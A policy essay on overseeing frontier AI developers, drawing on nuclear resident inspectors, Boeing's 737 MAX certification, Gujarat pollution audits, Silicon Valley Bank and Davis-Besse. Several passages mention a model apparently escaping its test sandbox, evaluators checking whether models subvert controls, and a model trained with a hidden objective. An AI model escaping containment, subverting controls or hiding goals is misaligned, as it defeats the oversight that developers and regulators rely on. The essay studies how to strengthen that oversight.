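The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who read this literally conclude that the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model in a developer's sandbox. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have said the rules leave Europeans "unprotected" before a model is released.

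In Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said more forcefully that the law can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

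Each side has some support in the text. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. But those duties fall on providers of models on the market, and a model that escapes by accident has not been put on the market in any ordinary sense. The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission only if a test meant to stay in a sandbox became a real-world test when the model broke out. European courts have not yet settled the question, but the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may bring it before them.

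Even if the Commission is right, its authority over an unreleased model begins only when a sandbox fails, which is the event it wants to prevent. It would struggle to justify inspecting a sandbox that had not failed. It can still seek information indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe. The first formal requests asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The office would have much less basis for questioning a company that kept all its models for internal use.

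### How resident inspectors work

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, stations its own resident inspectors inside nuclear plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led it to expand the programme faster.

1. The NRC hires and trains the inspector and assigns them to a site. The plant's owner has no say in the choice, and the NRC's ethics rules restrict inspectors' investments in the industry.
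2. The inspector works at the plant full time. Federal regulations make the owner provide an office there, free of rent, for the exclusive use of NRC staff.
3. The owner must give the inspector immediate access to the plant, equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have met the requirements for security, radiation protection and personal safety. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.
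4. On a typical day the inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logs and the latest problems that workers have reported, and attends a planning meeting. They then choose some maintenance or testing to watch. Specialists from the NRC's regional office visit for subjects that need deeper knowledge.
5. The inspector reports to a supervisor in the regional office, and the NRC publishes its inspection reports.
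6. After at most seven years the inspector moves on, so that friendship with the staff does not weaken their judgement.

A resident inspector lets the agency learn what a plant's owner does, often on the day it happens. The owner still writes the logs and runs the meetings, but it can't easily prepare for someone who is always there and may walk into any room. Plant owners in effect pay for the inspectors through the NRC's fees, but they cannot hire or dismiss them.

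### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar for AI. Evaluators would work inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's, and would publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

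The companies then negotiated terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek to approve the full text.

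Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

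On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.
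- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and assess the company's monitors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

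Transluce's terms are the easiest to examine because it published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment and will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

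| | NRC resident inspectors | Anthropic and Faculty | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | The NRC, which charges plant owners fees | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| What may they see? | What a regular employee may see, without notice | Promised access like an employee's; details unsettled in October | Selected models, records and staff |
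| To whom do they report? | The NRC's regional office; the NRC publishes reports | Reporting terms unsettled in October | OpenAI and the public, with redactions; Transluce also reports to the board committee |
| What if the company refuses access? | It breaks federal rules, and the NRC can penalise it | The evaluator has no legal power to insist | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee, and can disclose the refusal |

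The biggest difference is that the embedded evaluators do not work for a government. Transluce's terms do not include a separate report to an agency, so officials would learn only what the public learns after OpenAI's redactions. An agency could still use such a report to decide what to demand under its own powers.

Critics focused on how far these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. In the same report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)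 welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but thinks the company has not kept Altman's promise. This seems fair. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up early in 2027, which will better show whether the narrow terms are temporary.

The companies have a legitimate reason for caution. An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor, and every extra person with access is a possible source of leaks. A nuclear inspector is less of a commercial threat because most American reactors use decades-old designs. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving at two laboratories at once. Watching the evaluators would make it harder for employees to speak frankly to them. Making the evaluators government employees would help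 protect trade secrets, since US federal employees who disclose them without authority can face criminal charges.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell an agency things that no document contains, such as a warning a manager dismissed in conversation. The information may arrive in time to act on it, or years too late. The company cannot edit what employees say, but it can make them afraid to speak. The employee may also know only part of what happened, or have a grievance.

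SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a message board while repairing a server might not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. In Europe, the AI Office opened a confidential online reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

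Neither arrangement was designed with embedded evaluators in mind. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. This gap became a practical concern when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

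OpenAI disputes their account, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will hear less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Under Apollo's pilot, an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact the evaluators, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, a condition few people with a complaint about their employer would accept.

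### What an inspector on site can miss

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what investigators gain by being on site. METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even so, they had far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they relied heavily on AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

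Inspectors can also see signs of a problem without recognising it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage developed. The Government Accountability Office later found that they had seen some of the symptoms but had not understood their significance, partly because the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer.

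Motives are even harder to observe. A resident inspector can see a manager stop a training run after an alarm, but not whether the manager did it out of concern or because someone was watching. Many important judgements also leave no record. If a team decides over lunch not to run a test because the result might delay a release, there is no test result to disclose and no formal meeting for an inspector to attend. An employee might mention the decision later, but Apollo can publish what it learns in such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to say so, but the public may learn nothing more about a decision that nobody wrote down.

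## Leaving the checks to company staff or private auditors

An agency that cannot hire enough experts can have the companies' own experts do some of the checks. Aviation regulators have done this for decades, because the engineers who design a new aircraft usually understand it best. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

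The agency can authorise some of the company's employees to make findings on the agency's behalf, or it can rely on a private firm to audit the company. Employees know the product and hear about problems early, but the company controls their pay and promotion. Auditors depend less on the company because they have other clients, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Most proposals for AI rely on auditors, although the best-documented failure of delegation involves employees.

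### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA certifies that its design meets federal standards. The Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer run a unit of its own staff to do much of this work. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" act for the FAA when they check that designs and systems comply with the rules, but they remain Boeing employees.

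Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

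The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, in which they received about 600,000 pages of records. Much of what they found about MCAS comes from Boeing's internal documents:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
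- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The meeting notes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA.
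- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused the MCAS software to push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

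Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, when certification work on the MAX peaked. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. A representative who reported a problem to the FAA might delay an aircraft that colleagues' and managers' careers depended on.

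The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that some omissions broke no FAA rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for instance. A law against false statements would therefore not have covered some of the most important omissions. An agency that delegates checks needs the right to be told about doubts and bad test results as well as completed findings.

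Delegation was only one of the causes. The FAA's own officials approved the change to the manual, and its offices communicated badly about MCAS. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. An agency normally delegates routine matters and keeps the novel ones, but it often depends on the company to tell it which matters are novel. Boeing made MCAS look like a small addition, so the system received less scrutiny.

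### The reforms and the door plug

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each new representative and provides advisers for representatives to consult. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties. Before delegating findings on critical design features to a company, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

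The FAA had already taken one task back from Boeing's staff in November 2019, when its own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair, closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and made no record of the work.

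FAA inspectors had cleared that aircraft about ten weeks earlier. The missing bolts were behind a cabin wall, and the inspectors had no record that would have led them to look there. Using government inspectors instead of the company's own therefore did not catch the fault. The board's final report in 2025 blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA because its inspections had not dealt effectively with Boeing's repeated failures to document such work.

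An expert panel required by the 2020 act published its report in February 2024, a few weeks after the accident. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit of representatives so that managers had less opportunity to interfere, but managers could still retaliate against the representatives. After the accident the FAA limited production of the MAX and sent more inspectors to the factories. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. One advantage of this arrangement over full delegation is that officials still do the work regularly, so they keep their skills and can compare their results with the company's.

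No AI law yet lets a developer's employees make findings for an agency, but lawmakers could easily create such a role. A statute could give official status to the senior managers who would review safety cases under OpenAI's proposal, and an understaffed agency might welcome the arrangement. The managers would be in the same position as Boeing's representatives unless the law gave the agency a say in appointing them and protected them from dismissal. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety employees in 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

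### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Private auditors depend less on one employer, but they still need clients. The best evidence on how this affects their work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an environmental auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

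The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the rules.

A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $210 to $320. A thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. The board did not trust the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Several reputable auditors had reduced or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

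Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample contained 473 plants, most of them in the textile industry. They randomly selected 233 for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system worked as follows:

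1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Other experts, mostly from engineering colleges and similar institutions, repeated the measurements after a randomly chosen 20% of visits, typically within a week. The auditors knew this might happen.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

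The new system made auditors' reports much more accurate, though they still made some plants look cleaner than they were. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell in a narrow band just below the legal limit, compared with 19% in the independent checks. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so the gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25. Across the pollutants, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. This 80% fall implies a drop from about 29% of readings to about 6%.

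The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre. Particle emissions fell too, though the average plant still exceeded the legal limit.

In another part of the experiment, government teams inspected randomly chosen plants more than twice as often as the rest. The board issued more citations but few additional costly penalties. In the preliminary results, the effect on pollution was about half as large as that of the audit reform and could have been due to chance. Improving the existing auditors' incentives apparently reduced pollution more than adding inspections that seldom led to serious penalties.

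Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear from their results whether random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the higher fee mattered most. Under the old system, plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and the new fee was nearly double that. The reform was still cheap, as the researchers estimated that it added about $580 per plant a year, including the repeat measurements.

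Even so, the board did not put random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks into effect until January 2015, though its leaders had approved them in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

A government could easily copy random assignment and a central fund by collecting a fee from each developer and choosing the auditor itself. This would remove the auditor's reason to please the company. The government would need enough qualified auditors who do no other business with the developers.

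Repeat checks are harder to transfer to frontier AI. The Gujarat experts could measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar answer, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 analysis by three former officials and policy specialists, notes that models outgrow standard tests, that results carry uncertainty nobody reports, and that a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree, and an agency could not easily pay them according to their accuracy.

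One solution is for the agency to test auditors with a problem it already knows the answer to. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to test a monitor by secretly adding $20 to a cash register and seeing whether the cashier reports a surplus. They thought this might be impractical for pollution, since the board would have to ask some plants to pollute more. Such tests are much more feasible for AI. A developer could train an isolated copy of a model to misbehave in a specific way, or switch off a monitor on a test system, and the agency could see whether the auditor noticed.

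Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered it. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. An agency that tests auditors this way must therefore give them realistic access, because otherwise a failed test would show only that they had too little access.

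The small number of developers also makes random checks less effective. A Gujarat team with 15 plants made 45 visits a year. If experts independently rechecked 20% of visits, the chance that such a team escaped every check was

0.8⁴⁵ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. An auditor that examines one AI developer a year would escape 80% of the time. To deter careless work, the agency would have to recheck part of every audit.

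### The schemes on offer

California's legislators have considered two bills on private checks. A 2025 draft of one, SB 813, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to seek the least demanding certifier. A careless certifier would be worse than none, because its certificates would make it harder for victims to sue.

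A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have received reports of misconduct. Enrolment makes it easier to trace a bad auditor but does not show that the others are competent.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. OpenAI's federal blueprint, which draws on the Illinois law among others, would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Khan points out that such an audit tests whether a company has complied with its own framework, however modest, but not whether its public report is complete or whether it had good reason to redact parts of it. Khan also notes that no established group of certified assessors exists to do this work.

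Under the voluntary White House accord, six technology companies agreed to have an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. A company could hire a friendly auditor, or ignore a critical one, without breaking any law.

The draft Great American AI Act would create a licensing system for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit models. According to Transformer, it would move CAISSI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and supervise the auditors. A frontier developer would have to engage one but could reject its recommendations. The draft would authorise $100 million for the centre, which would need much of that money to supervise the auditors properly.

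In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body funded by the industry. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

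| Scheme | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Must the company act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The board, but seldom in practice | The board could penalise pollution |
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | Central fund | Independent experts, after 20% of visits | The board could penalise pollution |
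| SB 813 (2025 draft) | The developer, from designated bodies | Probably the developer | The Attorney General | Only if it wants the certificate |
| AB 1405 (2025 draft) | The company | The company | A state agency registers auditors and receives complaints | No general duty |
| OpenAI's blueprint, drawing on Illinois and other states | The developer | The developer | No established certification system | The audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework |
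| White House accord | No public body has the power to choose | No public funding | The administration had not explained its monitoring by November 2026 | No, the accord is voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, from licensed bodies | Probably the developer | CAISSI | No |
| Industry-funded regulator | The regulator does the testing | The industry | A federal agency, on the FINRA model | Review would eventually be a condition of release |
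| Hadfield's regulatory market | The developer, from licensed providers | The developer | The government | Yes, to stay in good standing |

None of the AI schemes assigns auditors at random, and most let the developer choose its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The industry-funded regulator would depend least on any single developer, because a developer could not switch to another regulator after a bad result. But it would still depend on developers as a group for its funding. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

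FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry has. The Council proposal warns that this protection can weaken as those representatives acquire interests of their own. It suggests keeping industry money away from the people who write the safety standards and using it to build shared testing tools. It also calls for the law to guarantee access to models, which now depends on each company's consent.

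The body would also hold information that FINRA has never had to protect. It would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models, making it an obvious target for foreign spies, and its findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons might need to be secret. Greater secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the body was doing its job.

### The case for regulatory markets

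Hadfield goes further than any of these schemes and would create an industry of private regulators. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies under supervision. A regulatory market would work in four stages:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
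2. The government licenses several private providers that have shown they can achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must sign up with a provider, which translates the outcome into technical and organisational requirements and enforces them.
4. The government checks the providers' results and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

Hadfield's main argument is that someone still has to invent the best way to test or control a frontier model, and that a government drafting rules is poorly suited to doing so. Private providers could raise capital, pay competitive salaries and compete to find methods that are effective and cheap. She expects them to produce better technology than a single body such as FINRA, which has a monopoly over its members and which some critics consider too much like a government department.

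She accepts that providers would want to please their customers, but argues that a provider that lets standards slip can lose its licence, and with it the whole business. Companies could then move to another provider, so the government could revoke a licence without halting the industry. Providers would also have a reason to expose rivals that misled officials. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, and may be less likely.

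The Gujarat evidence counts against this argument. Auditors there competed for customers and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports, yet false reporting was routine. The price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one properly. Duflo and colleagues also cite theoretical work on credit ratings in which more competition makes the ratings less informative, because customers can choose the agency that gives them the rating they want. Hadfield could fairly reply that Gujarat's board rarely used its powers, whereas her proposal requires active supervision. But then accurate reporting would depend mainly on that supervision, and competition would help only if the supervision worked.

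Frontier AI may also be too small a market. Hadfield expects there to be fewer providers than companies, which would make the providers easier to supervise. But with six developers and three providers, each provider would have two customers on average. Losing one would cost it about half its income, so it would have a strong reason to keep both happy. If the government revoked one provider's licence, only two providers would remain, and the government might hesitate to revoke another. Regulatory markets look more promising for the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring or medicine, where there are enough customers for real competition and officials can count more of the errors.

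### Who can recognise a good auditor?

All these schemes depend on someone in government who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Hadfield concedes that the integrity of her model "rests entirely" on the government's capacity to regulate the providers. She argues that this is easier than regulating developers directly, because officials can judge an outcome without knowing the best way to achieve it.

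Judging a provider by its customers' outcomes is reasonable when those outcomes happen often, as car accidents do, but much less so for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government allows a 1% chance of catastrophe a year among a provider's customers, but a lax provider's customers have a 5% chance. If the years are independent, the lax provider has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 95% for a provider that just meets the limit. Officials would therefore learn very little from five quiet years about which kind of provider they had licensed. They would have to examine its methods, which takes experts of the kind that agencies struggle to hire.

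Delegation can still reduce the number of experts an agency needs. A team that tests auditors with planted flaws and repeats the most important parts of each audit can be much smaller than one that does every audit itself. In Gujarat, experts outside the board did the rechecking, and they needed to recheck only a fifth of visits. UK AISI probably has enough technical staff to check audits this way for six developers, but it would need the legal power to see the audits. CAISI would find this harder on its present budget.

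But with so few developers, a government that can check the auditors could almost do the audits itself. Khan suggests that for roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. The government would need access to models, testing methods and technical talent that it now largely lacks. Private auditors would need the same things and would hire from the same small group of people, so outsourcing the audits would not by itself relieve the shortage.

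## Acting on what is found: orders, halts and fines

An auditor can tell the agency that a developer's safeguards are failing, but this improves safety only once someone makes the developer change something. Regulators usually do this in steps, starting with a question and ending, if necessary, with an order or a fine. The table compares the steps in two older industries with those for AI. Mondaq describes the European ones, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House.

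| Step | US banks | US nuclear plants | EU AI Office | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Examination | Request for information or inspection | Request for information | Incident report, or an auditor's referral within 72 hours |
| Finding | "Matter requiring attention" | Notice of violation | The office's own evaluation of the model | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk |
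| Chance to put it right | Memorandum of understanding | Promise to act by a certain date | Commitments or corrective measures | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
| Order | Cease-and-desist order | Order changing the plant's licence | Restriction or withdrawal of the model | Suspension for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |
| Fine | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order |

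Each regulatory step is harder than the last. An official needs only a suspicion to question a company, but an order has to survive a court challenge from the company, which knows the facts better. For AI, the evidence may also be getting harder to interpret. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

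Officials also expect more blame for halting a safe model than for failing to halt a dangerous one. The company can calculate what it lost from a halt, but when a halt prevents an accident, nobody can prove that the accident would have happened.

Some invented figures show how much a demand for proof can matter. Suppose a three-week halt would cost a developer and its customers $2 billion, and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the agency's suspicion is right. The halt is worthwhile if the chance that the suspicion is right exceeds

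2 / 100 = 2%.

But an official who expects to have to show that the danger is more likely than not will wait until the chance exceeds 50%. When the chance is between those two figures, the official does nothing, although a halt would be better.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. By then, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

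That number overstates how well informed the supervisors were. The Federal Reserve's list of open findings includes sanctions checks, suppliers and software development, none of which brought the bank down. Supervisors did not criticise how the bank modelled interest-rate risk until November 2022, four months before it failed. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* notes that they had rated the bank's management "satisfactory" and its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) "strong" at times when both had problems.

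They were also slow to act on what they had found. In August 2022 staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, a fairly mild agreement in which a bank promises to correct its faults. They hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

The Federal Reserve's official review (2023) put most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors but said that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". It said staff kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus when they already had enough to act. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, partly blamed a policy change under his predecessor that had encouraged less assertive supervision. According to the law firm Davis Polk, however, a report by the Fed's Inspector General criticised the supervisory staff more heavily and did not attribute their failings to a softer culture. The disagreement matters for an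 AI agency because new leaders can reverse a policy much faster than they can teach staff to recognise which of 31 problems is urgent.

Congress had already tried to limit this kind of delay with a 1991 law that requires bank regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The law did not help here because Silicon Valley Bank's official capital figures left out most of the losses on its bonds and looked healthy almost to the end. An AI law could similarly require a halt if, for instance, a developer's monitors stop working, but it would be useful only if it specified the right measurement.

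### The Davis-Besse reactor

By 2001, several American reactors had developed cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water could escape. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, wanted plants at high risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

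On 21 November 2001 the NRC staff's most senior manager, William Travers, sent the agency's commissioners an order changing the plant's licence. In the covering memorandum, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers (2001) wrote that staff intended the order to take effect immediately. It would have required the plant to shut down by 31 December, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

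The NRC never issued the order. FirstEnergy agreed to shut down by 16 February and to take extra precautions until then, and the NRC's staff accepted. That date is almost exactly halfway between 31 December and 31 March, which suggests bargaining, though FirstEnergy also made technical arguments for the delay. The inspection found cracks in five of the 69 nozzles. On 7 March, according to GAO (2004), the company found a pineapple-sized cavity in the vessel's lid. The corrosion had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving little more than a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

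The NRC's Inspector General investigated the delay. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that he found staff had allowed it largely because they were concerned about the cost to FirstEnergy. He also concluded that the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, objected strongly. In the NRC (2003) letter defending the decision, he called the draft order a precaution that became unnecessary once the company agreed to a date. An official in the Inspector General's office later told ENR that the report did not accuse staff of sacrificing safety or of giving too much weight to money.

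GAO, Congress's auditor, was more critical of how the NRC made its decision. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the agency had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, so staff adapted guidance written for another purpose. Staff also underestimated the risk, and even their estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

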